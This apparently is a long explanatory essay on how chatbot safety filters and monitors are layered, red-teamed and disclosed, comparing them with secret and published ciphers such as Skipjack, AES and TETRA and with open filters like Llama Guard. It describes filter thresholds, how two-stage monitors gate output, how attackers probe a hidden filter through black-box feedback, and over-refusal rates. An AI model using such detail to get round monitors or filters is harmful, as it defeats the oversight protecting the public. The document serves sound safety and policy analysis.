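# Publishing evidence that chatbot safeguards work without revealing how the filters are built

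## What a chatbot filter is and what can be said about it in public

A chatbot filter is an automated system, separate from the chatbot's language model, that screens users' messages or the chatbot's answers and blocks some of them. Engineers usually call it a classifier because it sorts text into classes such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use filters to screen for requests ranging from spam and malware to help with biological weapons.

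A filter is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that stops or limits misuse of a deployed AI system. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, divides safeguards into three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep some people away from the system altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the protection effective as attacks change.

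Regulators, customers and researchers want evidence that chatbot filters work. A complete description of a filter could help the people it is meant to stop, but a bare assurance gives outsiders nothing to check. This dilemma is older than chatbots. Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, dates from 1883.

### One request, followed through the layers

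A user who asks why a respiratory virus is growing poorly in a laboratory culture could be a doctoral student or someone planning an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the tests and safeguards of the company's most capable public model. It lists such troubleshooting among the "dual-use" help that OpenAI restricts, meaning help that serves both medicine and weapons.

A request may first go through an input filter, which often gives each message a harmfulness score and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes two ways to use a filter named Jev. In the simple arrangement, the gate blocks any input that scores 0.50 or more and sends the rest to the model. The tiered arrangement adds a second check for doubtful cases. It blocks inputs that score 0.90 or more and passes those below 0.30 without further review. For inputs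 in between, the model writes an answer, Jev scores it, and the gate blocks it if it scores 0.50 or more. In the experiment, the unprotected model gave 774 answers that were not refusals. The tiered gate would have blocked 481 of them at the input, let 214 through without review, and sent 79 for a second check. Changing either threshold moves both harmless and harmful messages between these groups.

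A safeguard can block a request, add a warning to the model's instructions, or rewrite a harmful answer after the model has produced it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in South-East Asian languages, compared the three methods. Blocking requests made responses safer but left significantly more requests without a useful reply, and the other two methods did better overall.

If the message passes the filter, the model may still refuse, because its developer has trained it to. OpenAI scores Astra without filters at 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to severe biological requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. The company trains these refusals separately from the filters so that a prompt that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

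In higher-risk uses of Astra, output filters monitor patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes or ends the response. All conversations also pass through two monitors. A fast classifier flags messages about biology, chemistry or cyber attacks, and a slower reasoning model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

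Not every product has one filter before the model and another after it. Anthropic merged the two in a later version of its Constitutional Classifiers because an answer can look harmless until the reader sees the question. Jev's output review covered only the answer.

Some misuse becomes apparent only later. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a technique that summarises individual interactions, then searches the summaries for patterns that no single chat would reveal. The company's investigators also follow hacker forums and social media. The last layer of safeguards applies to accounts. OpenAI may monitor a suspicious account more closely or apply stricter blocking to it, and in serious cases it suspends or bans the user. It can also loosen the rules for vetted users, so a life-sciences organisation may get an answer about viruses that an unvetted user would not.

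### Attackers, testers and false alarms

Whether a filter works depends on who is trying to get past it, so a claim that it works means little without a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. For Astra's biological safeguards, OpenAI considered both a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) combines three tiers of capability with four roles (the developer, the company that deploys the model, the end user, and anyone who retrains the model or builds on it) and treats each rating of a control as applying to a specific adversary. Fifteen of the twenty controls in that survey already had commercial technology behind them, but that readiness held only when the deployer cooperated and the user had low to medium capability.

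A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful questions in a domain, is more serious. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a weapon would need tailored help at many steps, so it worries less about one answer that gets past one layer of safeguards than about a method that works repeatedly. It also concedes that any deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make them take an attacker considerable time and effort to find.

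Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI ran its own searches using the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and it added mitigations. One measured part of its automated red-teaming took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. A team's failure to find serious jailbreaks therefore partly reflects its access and budget.

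The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent, counting both the model's own refusals and the filters' blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement issued two days before the release, warned that the extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

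### Six levels of disclosure

A company can describe a safeguard in more or less detail, and each further level gives something to honest readers and something to attackers.

| Level | What the company publishes | What a reader learns | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | That a safeguard exists | That the company has considered misuse | A warning to expect resistance |
| 2 | What kind of safeguard it is | Which kinds of failure to ask about | A hint about which methods to skip |
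| 3 | What it should block | A standard to hold the company to | The position of the line, and what lies just outside it |
| 4 | How testers tried it, and the results | An estimate of its strength against those attacks | Rough odds, and the subject with the weakest score |
| 5 | Its architecture and thresholds | Whether the design has gaps that the tests could miss | A map of what each part screens, and the score that triggers a block |
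| 6 | Its weights, training data and prompts | The means to repeat the tests and devise new ones | A private copy to practise on, with no account to lose |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and prompts are the written instructions that its operator gives it. The levels describe amounts of detail, and companies do not go through them in order. An overview that OpenAI issued in October 2025 stays mostly at level 2 on this subject, naming "hash-matching" (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and "blocklists" without further detail. The Astra card goes further by naming restricted areas, giving test results and outlining the two-stage monitor, but it does not give the scores at which either stage acts. OpenAI calls the card a public summary of an internal report and says that the full version contains details attackers might use. It also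 keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios from the public, though it showed them to selected outside experts.

That last arrangement matters because developers can disclose information without publishing it. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers give outside reviewers their full justification for trusting a safeguard and post a public version, redacted if necessary. An expert under a confidentiality agreement can then see level 5 while everyone else sees level 4. The public then has to trust the expert, and will want to know who chose and paid for the review.

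Of the items in the table, test results seem to offer the best balance, since they tell readers a great deal and attackers fairly little, but they still need care. OpenAI reports a score of 0.998 for Astra on severe biological requests, while SecureBio reports a refusal rate of 82.9 per cent for Astra on biology. These figures may both be right, because the two organisations used different requests and grading methods, and the first figure covers the model alone while the second includes further safeguards. If a company publishes a result without its test set, readers can't tell whether it raised the score by choosing easier questions.

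### What a hidden filter gives away

No company can keep a public filter entirely secret, because using the chatbot reveals something about it. Users learn from each answer or block whether the filter permitted their request. Computer scientists call this black-box access, meaning that users see the inputs and outputs and infer the rest. Products often reveal a little more. For example, when OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour by the model pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may see a request to review the action before continuing. In software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops instead.

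Outsiders get only patchy information this way. A user who receives a refusal may not know whether the model declined or a filter intervened. Anthropic can also respond to a suspicious message by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply, and the result may look like an ordinary, rather cautious answer. Users who probe repeatedly can lose their accounts, although Ansari lists as one threat a single person who spreads questions across many false identities.

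In its own testing, OpenAI told outside red-teamers which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and it reports that this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. Attackers without that feedback have to work more slowly, so secrecy about a filter delays them. The length of the delay depends on how many people are probing the filter and how freely they share what they find.

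### Two worked examples

Even honest figures can mislead, and two simple calculations show how.

Suppose a filter screens 10 million chats, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 99 per cent of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 99 harmful chats and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 per cent of its flags are correct, even though both rates sound excellent.

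This happens because harmful chats are rare, which neither percentage shows. A company that banned every flagged user would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one, which is a good reason for a second check. If a slower monitor kept 99 per cent of the true flags and wrongly kept 1 per cent of the false ones, about 98 harmful and 100 harmless chats would remain, and half the flags would be right. (That assumes the second monitor doesn't tend to misjudge the same harmless chats as the first, which is optimistic.) The problem is pressing because Anthropic's filters have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. To judge a filter, a reader needs the detection rate, the false positive rate, some idea of how common the harm is, and an account of what the company does with a flag.

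The second calculation puts an upper bound on the success rate when a test records no successes. Suppose red-teamers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report claims no complications. With 3,000 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, all 3,000 attempts would fail less than one time in twenty.

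A bound of 0.1 per cent per attempt can still leave a high risk from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success if it is a universal jailbreak. At exactly that rate, an attacker who made 3,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A larger problem is that the bound assumes the attempts are independent. Unlike surgical patients, attackers learn from previous attempts. They read each refusal, change their approach and try again, so their chance of success can rise. Testers' attempts also resemble one another. If the 3,000 prompts were variations on ten ideas, and each idea either works or fails as a whole, the test is closer to ten trials than 3,000, and the upper bound on the chance that another idea from the same testers would work is about 26 per cent. The test gives no bound for methods that none of them thought of.

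OpenAI accounts for part of this in one of its tests of Astra, which it runs on the model without its filters. Automated attackers adapt over several turns of conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is closer to a real attacker's situation, but the result still depends on how good the automated attackers are.

### The worry about publishing and the worry about secrecy

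One argument for withholding details of a filter is that secrecy can make a well-built system harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it operates. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) grant this point in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, even though they argue for openness. The argument may be stronger for filters than for ordinary software. A programmer can often repair a software flaw completely, and publishing the flaw after that does little damage. But if OpenAI is right that some universal jailbreaks will probably always exist, a detailed account of a filter could help attackers for as long as the filter is in use. The harm a company is trying to prevent may also be mass casualties, which makes its caution about giving attackers even small advantages easier to understand.

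Hall and colleagues counter that a vulnerability exists whether or not anybody has published an attack. Hiding a weak system doesn't fix it, and it shuts out people who might have noticed the weakness. Without outside checks, a company can come to believe its own assurances, or spend less on safety than its customers suppose, because they can't tell the difference. Security researchers have dealt for decades with firms that answered reports of flaws with legal threats, and Hall and colleagues find similar barriers around AI, including terms of service that discourage the study of vulnerabilities.

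Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who cautions that published code becomes safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws this reveals. They favour graded disclosure, in which the developer hears of a flaw before the public does, and they want companies to state plainly in their threat models what a system does not protect against. They do not ask companies to publish every detail.

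Much of the disagreement is about how much of the withheld detail a patient attacker could recover by probing. If an attacker could recover most of it, secrecy causes some delay but also prevents everyone else from checking the safeguards. Withholding does more good when probing would not reveal the detail, as with a worked-out attack scenario, and the company then has the better argument. Neither side can settle the question in general because the answer varies from one detail to the next.

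### Five questions for every case

The cases range from secret ciphers of the 1990s to chatbots of 2026. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

1. What did the company or agency claim? "We have a filter" and "no tester found a universal jailbreak" need very different evidence.
2. What did it publish? The six levels give a scale for the answer.
3. What did it withhold, and why? Danger to the public is one reason; commercial advantage is another, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside.
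4. Who could check the claim? It might be anyone with a computer, a few chosen experts, or nobody beyond the company's own staff.
5. What happened afterwards? A later break, a repair or a long quiet period under heavy attack can change what the original claim was worth.

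## Secret and published ciphers: Skipjack, AES and TETRA

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. Governments and standards bodies have published some ciphers and kept others secret. Outsiders eventually examined several of the secret ones, so it is possible to check what the secrecy achieved.

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an article on military cryptography that security should depend on the key alone. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* traces the whole debate about open and closed systems back to this principle. The principle limits what a designer may rely on, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a cipher or imply that publication makes a cipher stronger. An army can keep its cipher secret and still follow Kerckhoffs, provided the cipher would stay secure if the enemy captured a machine. Relying on the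 key is also practical, because an army can replace a lost key the next day but would have to replace its equipment if its security depended on a design that the enemy had learned.

### Five reviewers and a classified cipher

In April 1993 the American government proposed Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls and data while letting the police listen in with legal authority. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that under this arrangement, called key escrow, each encrypted conversation began with a copy of its key, locked under another key that the government knew. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and the government classified it as secret. The government therefore had to persuade the public to trust a cipher that they could not inspect, designed by an agency whose job included reading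 other people's messages.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited eleven outside experts to examine Skipjack. They had to obtain a security clearance and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They wrote *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993).

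At a three-day meeting in June, the cipher's designer gave the reviewers a complete description of it, with the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team went through the team's results. Denning then ran statistical tests at the NSA, using its Cray supercomputer and with help from its programmers. *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993) describes one set of tests, which examined the cycles that appear when a program repeatedly feeds a cipher's results back into it. Other tests found no correlation between the scrambled text and the key or the original message. Denning also studied whether differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes in a message alter the output, could recover a key faster than trying every key, and the group concluded that it could not. Kent compared Skipjack with ciphers he already knew that protected classified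 data.

The review took just over five weeks. The reviewers admitted that they could not repeat the NSA's own evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. They concentrated on the agency's design and evaluation process and added some tests of their own. Their independence was also limited, since Maher was then working on AT&T's use of the encryption chip in a telephone security device.

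### Thirty-six years

Part of the verdict concerns brute force, meaning an attack that tries every key. A key of *N* bits has 2ᴺ possible values. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, and those of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's published cipher of the time, had 56, so Skipjack had 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 halvings, or 36 years, to cancel that factor. Breaking Skipjack by brute force in 2029 would then cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993.

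The reviewers also imagined a machine with 1.2 billion chips, each costing a dollar and performing a billion steps a second. Skipjack takes 32 steps to encrypt a block, so this machine would need about 32 million seconds, or one year, to try all 2⁸⁰ keys. Anyone could check this calculation or dispute its assumptions without a security clearance. One assumption no longer held by 1998. The reviewers had chosen DES as a benchmark because nobody had shown that they could break it, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had since built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. Skipjack still had 16.8 million times as many possible keys as DES.

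The reviewers' second conclusion was that there was no significant risk of a shortcut, an attack that exploits the cipher's structure to avoid searching all the keys. Readers had to take their word for this. Brickell and colleagues' third conclusion, which bears directly on Kerckhoffs's principle, was that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. They had assumed throughout their analysis that an attacker knew it. The government wanted secrecy because publication would have revealed classified design techniques and let manufacturers build devices that worked with Clipper phones but did not give the police access.

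### What the review left out

In June 1994 The New York Times (1994) reported that Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had found a flaw in how Clipper gave police access to conversations. The flaw allowed two people to use the system's strong encryption while making their conversation unreadable to the police, which the system was designed to prevent. It did not help an eavesdropper read anyone's conversation. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users security while allowing lawful wiretaps.

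Blaze did not need to know the secret algorithm to find the flaw. The government had withheld Skipjack partly to stop people from using the encryption without allowing wiretaps, and the flaw let them do that while Skipjack was still classified. The secrecy therefore failed to achieve one of its stated aims, because of a flaw in a part of the system that the interim report had not assessed.

The reviewers had acknowledged this gap, writing that the security of a conversation depended on the whole system. They deferred the rest to a final report because the government was still designing the key escrow. Their verdict on the cipher has held up reasonably well. The government declassified Skipjack in 1998, and within a year Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, or repeated steps. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every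 key, and it did not work on the full cipher. Still, a margin of one round is thin, and the public could not have learned that from the reviewers' finding of "no significant risk".

A favourable review of one component is weak evidence about the rest of the product. An outside expert who confirms that a chatbot's filter catches dangerous questions about biology hasn't shown that every route into the model passes through the filter, or that the company acts on what the filter flags. A useful public verdict needs to list what the reviewers examined and what they did not.

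### An open competition and a secret standard

By contrast, NIST chose the replacement for DES through a public competition. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to submit designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), on condition that they publish them. It accepted fifteen candidates in 1998, and rival teams and independent researchers spent the next two years attacking them. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the official standard in 2001. Because the design was public, only each user's key had to stay secret. Every team gained when a rival's design failed, so the competition gave capable people a reason to look for flaws. The five reviewers invited to examine Skipjack had only a few weeks and no such incentive.

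TETRA shows what can happen when outsiders cannot examine a cipher. Police forces, armies and operators of power grids and railways use this radio standard in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995 with four secret ciphers, which manufacturers could see only under a strict confidentiality agreement. In 2023 Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm that had extracted the ciphers from a radio, announced five vulnerabilities in TETRA. The worst for industrial users was in the TEA1 cipher, which had an 80-bit key, like Skipjack, but discarded most of it in one step of the algorithm. In the journalist Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA “Backdoor”*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible committee, said that 32 bits remained.

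The loss of 48 bits makes a search about 280 trillion times shorter, and Midnight Blue could carry it out on a laptop from 1998. Murgatroyd declined to call this a backdoor and said that export controls had required the reduction. He also insisted that the key was 80 bits long, which was true but misleading about its strength. The Skipjack reviewers' arithmetic would have been worthless for TEA1, because counting keys is informative only if the cipher uses the whole key, and somebody has to read the algorithm to know whether it does.

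Secrecy explains less about the other four flaws. Murgatroyd said that they were all in the protocol, the rules by which radios and base stations communicate, which ETSI had published. If he is right, the flaws were publicly visible for a quarter of a century. Midnight Blue's account only partly agrees, since it places one of the four in the authentication algorithm, and authentication was among the parts that ETSI kept secret. The firm also argues that the secret ciphers had discouraged serious public research on TETRA as a whole. Both explanations may be partly true. Publishing a design doesn't ensure that anyone checks it, and people are less likely to do so when much of the system is secret.

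Midnight Blue first contacted the Dutch cyber-security authorities in December 2021 and waited 19 months before going public, to give users time to protect themselves. It published the ciphers and its findings but no working attack code. ETSI at first planned to keep its replacement ciphers secret as well, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. But in November 2023 ETSI (2023) announced that it would release all seven of its encryption algorithms, old and new, and said that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

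Releasing the ciphers settled at least one argument. Midnight Blue had noticed an odd component in another of them, TEA3. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who told him it was not a weakness, and Zetter pointed out that they would say so in any case. Two years later, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) reported that part of the cipher splits into two smaller halves. This at first looked like a deliberate weakness, but the analysis did not lead to a practical attack. The official assurance was apparently sound, but outsiders could not tell while ETSI kept the cipher secret, because a government would say the same about a cipher it could break. The 2025 study also lists TEA7, one of the replacement ciphers, as obviously weakened.

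### When openness makes no difference

These cases seem to favour openness, but they are a biased sample, since a secret cipher that never breaks rarely becomes famous. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, proved that under certain ideal conditions a system is equally secure whether it is open or closed.

His proof uses reliability growth theory, which describes how software improves as testers find bugs and programmers remove them. Suppose that bug *i* causes failures at an average rate of *E*ᵢ per test. After *t* random tests, the chance that nobody has found it is e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*). Testers soon find the bugs that cause frequent failures, which leaves many rare ones. Adding up the failure rates of the remaining bugs gives, for a large system over a wide range of *t*,

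*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *E* is the chance that the next test causes a failure and *K* reflects the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing therefore halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that closing the system makes bugs λ times harder to find. If the defenders did all their testing with full access and only the attackers lack it, the failure rate drops to *K*/λ*t*, so secrecy helps. But if the testers also lacked full access, their *t* tests were only as effective as *t*/λ tests with it. The extra bugs left in place raise the failure rate by a factor of λ, and the attackers' lack of access lowers it by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

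Suppose λ is 5, and 10,000 hours of open testing produce a system that takes an attacker about 10,000 hours to break. If the system is closed, the same testing is only as effective as 2,000 hours of open testing. An attacker with full access could then break the system in about 2,000 hours, but an attacker without that access would take five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

The result holds only if there are many independent bugs, which are found at random and fixed immediately. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions, and he spent most of his paper on how they fall short.

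- Repairs are often slow. Anderson cites evidence that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time that customers reported them.
- Bugs can be related. Few outsiders studied the processors that protect cash-machine PINs during their first two decades or so. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value.
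- Hostile testers find more than paid ones. When Sky encrypted the television channel that carried *Star Trek*, German students who could not subscribe legally put great energy into breaking the system.
- Attackers need only one bug. Imagine a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will come across one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's is about one in a thousand.

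*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that their finders announced to everyone at once with flaws that they first reported privately. According to a London School of Economics summary, the researchers used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same. That is close to what Anderson's theorem would suggest over the long run, though a similar total does not help a firm that was attacked in the first week.

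### When disclosure helps the defenders

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, examined which circumstances favour secrecy in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004). He began with the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships", which can't both be right in general. He used his model to assess separately how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

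| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

Programmers usually think of cases in the top left of the table, where disclosure brings large benefits and little harm, while generals usually think of cases in the bottom right, where the reverse is true. In the top right, the benefits and the harm are both large, so it matters a great deal who receives the information. In the bottom left, both are small, so the decision whether to disclose matters little.

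How much attackers gain depends largely on whether each attack is in effect the first. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), used the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first intruder. It works less well if intruders can come back, see what happened to the last one, and tell their friends. Most computer attacks meet all three conditions, so hidden tricks do badly against them. But an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists, and Swire concluded that the case for secrecy is stronger for surveillance than for barriers. A defender can also keep moving the pits, so that knowing where they used to be is useless.

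Swire admitted in a comment on the security writer Adam Shostack's blog that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. An exchange on a security mailing list was closer to a chatbot company's situation. A critic objected that attackers can run any program as many times as they like. Swire replied that they sometimes can't, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access (quoted in Aitel, 2004).

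### A filter on someone else's computer

Chatbot filters run on the provider's system, but attackers have almost continuous access to them. An attempt takes a few seconds of typing, the attacker sees whether an answer comes back, and a method that works can spread online within hours. By Swire's tests, hiding the design of a filter that visibly blocks requests should therefore delay attackers only for a limited time.

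A chatbot company has an advantage over the maker of a cipher because it sees every attempted attack. Someone with a recording of an encrypted radio call can try keys at home for years without the radio's owner knowing. Midnight Blue could not say whether anyone had exploited TEA1, because such eavesdropping leaves no trace. A chatbot company has a record of each message and can suspend an account during an attack. It can also change the filter for all its users at once, whereas an owner of TETRA radios must wait for new firmware or equipment. A company loses much of this advantage if it lets people download its filter, since they can then practise attacks in private. Monitoring accounts is like Swire's hidden camera, so there is a good case for keeping the methods confidential.

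The company can also argue from Anderson's model that secrecy lowers the failure rate to *K*/λ*t*, because its own staff can test the filter with full access while attackers work blind. The benefit depends on how much good testing the staff do, and Anderson's point about hostile testers suggests that outsiders would find flaws they miss. The company also can't count on its records to reveal every successful attack. A harmful exchange that the filter failed to recognise is usually unmarked among millions of ordinary ones, so someone has to notice it by other means.

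Repair is uncertain too. The proof assumes that a bug, once removed, stays removed and that no new one replaces it, but retraining a filter to catch one kind of message may weaken it against others, and engineers may not find out until somebody sends one. If OpenAI is right about universal jailbreaks, there may always be more flaws to find, and Anderson's million rare bugs describe the problem better than a list that defenders can work through.

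Different facts about one filter therefore belong in different parts of Swire's table. Publishing error rates on harmless questions helps customers and gives attackers little. Disclosing a jailbreak that still works would greatly help attackers, but it would also help other companies whose filters share the weakness, which is a reason to tell those companies privately. The signs that lead investigators to an account are closest to a military secret.

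### Why a filter has no key

Kerckhoffs's solution was to keep the key secret and publish the design if necessary. A company may not be able to do the same with a filter, because the filter's weights, the most obvious equivalent of the key, differ from a key in important ways.

Any random 80-bit string works equally well as a Skipjack key, so the owner can replace one key with another, and an attacker who knows the old key learns nothing about the new one. A filter's weights are not arbitrary in this way, because every version has to block roughly the same dangerous messages and let through roughly the same harmless ones. A message that gets past one version may therefore well get past the next. Retraining a filter is also slower and more expensive than issuing a new key.

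In a sound cipher, an attacker who tries a key with 79 of its 80 bits correct gets gibberish and can't tell that the key was close. A filter's decisions gradually leak information, so an attacker who keeps changing the wording of a request slightly can learn roughly what the filter blocks without ever seeing its weights.

A filter's threshold is a single number that is easy to change, but it makes a poor key because there are few sensible values to choose from. Swire's proposal for software suggests a better option. He proposed that software makers ship many slightly different versions of a program, so that an attack on one copy might fail on the next. A chatbot company could similarly switch at random among several filters, which would make an attacker's results less reliable. This would not help with messages that all the filters miss, and the company would have to test every version.

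The Skipjack reviewers could calculate their figure of 36 years from the number of keys an attacker would have to try. A filter has no key, so nobody can calculate a similar figure for it. Even with full inside access to a filter, reviewers can report only how long particular people searched for ways past it, with what help, and what they found.

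## Filters anyone can download: Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard

Some companies release a filter's weights so that anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Meta did this with Llama Guard in December 2023, and OpenAI did it with gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. These releases cover most of level 6 in the table of disclosure, though both companies withheld some of their training data. Both filters are language models that their developers retrained to judge text instead of answering it.

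### A fixed list and a written policy

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the filter. It receives a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories the text violates. An operator can also use the probability the filter gives to the first word as a score and choose a threshold.

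To train Llama Guard, Meta took users' opening messages from an Anthropic dataset and generated answers with one of its own models. Its in-house red team then labelled the results under six categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm. Meta used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 examples for training and the rest for testing. In some training examples, it deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", which taught the filter to apply only the categories it was given.

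Llama Guard 4 (2025) also examines images and has 14 categories, including indiscriminate weapons and false information about elections. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that also catalogues filters, lists every version of Llama Guard as not supporting user-defined categories. That is a little too strict, since the first version's score rose slightly when Inan and colleagues swapped in another company's categories. Still, Meta trained each version on one particular list of categories.

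gpt-oss-safeguard has no list of its own. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, an ordinary classifier never sees the policy it enforces. It infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, and its developer has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes two inputs, a policy in plain language and the content to judge, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A video-game forum could use it to find posts about cheating, then change the rule by editing a paragraph. OpenAI has since supplied some ready-made policies, and in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) it released a set for protecting teenagers.

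### The developers' own figures

Inan and colleagues scored the first Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a filter's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful content it catches. The area summarises both across all thresholds, and a perfect filter scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on user messages from Meta's own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public collection of real messages to a chatbot.

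The drop is less dramatic than it looks because the two scores have different baselines. A filter that guessed at random would score roughly the share of harmful messages in the test, which is about 0.48 for Meta's data and about 0.07 for ToxicChat. Llama Guard's 0.626 was also higher than the 0.588 scored by OpenAI's moderation service, a closed filter that developers use over the internet.

Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the model card on Llama Guard 4's download page, gives more practical figures. When the filter judged chatbot answers in English, it caught 69 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the harmless ones. In seven other languages it caught only 43 per cent of the harmful ones. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, the English rates would produce about 160 false alarms for every correct flag. Harmless answers in real traffic are probably easier to classify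 than those in Meta's test set, so the ratio in use should be lower, but nobody outside Meta can check this because the test set is private.

In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was right 46.3 per cent of the time on an internal test, and the smaller version 43.6 per cent. These scores understate how accurate the filter is on a single policy, because OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it judged every one correctly. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a filter that was right 92.6 per cent of the time on each would score 46.3 per cent overall. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so readers can't convert the scores into an error rate per policy.

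The same report has results on public data, which outsiders can come closer to repeating. The smaller model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 79.9 per cent on ToxicChat and 82.9 per cent on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for the second test, so someone who writes a different policy may get a different result. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and the reasoning that the model writes out may not reflect the policy it was given.

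### What the companies run themselves

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses in its own products. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 per cent on the internal test, about six points more than the larger open model, and the two were level on the 2022 dataset. In areas such as biology, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to review what fast classifiers flag, as in Astra's two-stage monitor. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of all the computing. Downloading gpt-oss-safeguard therefore gives a researcher a relative of one component, without the fast classifiers or OpenAI's internal policies.

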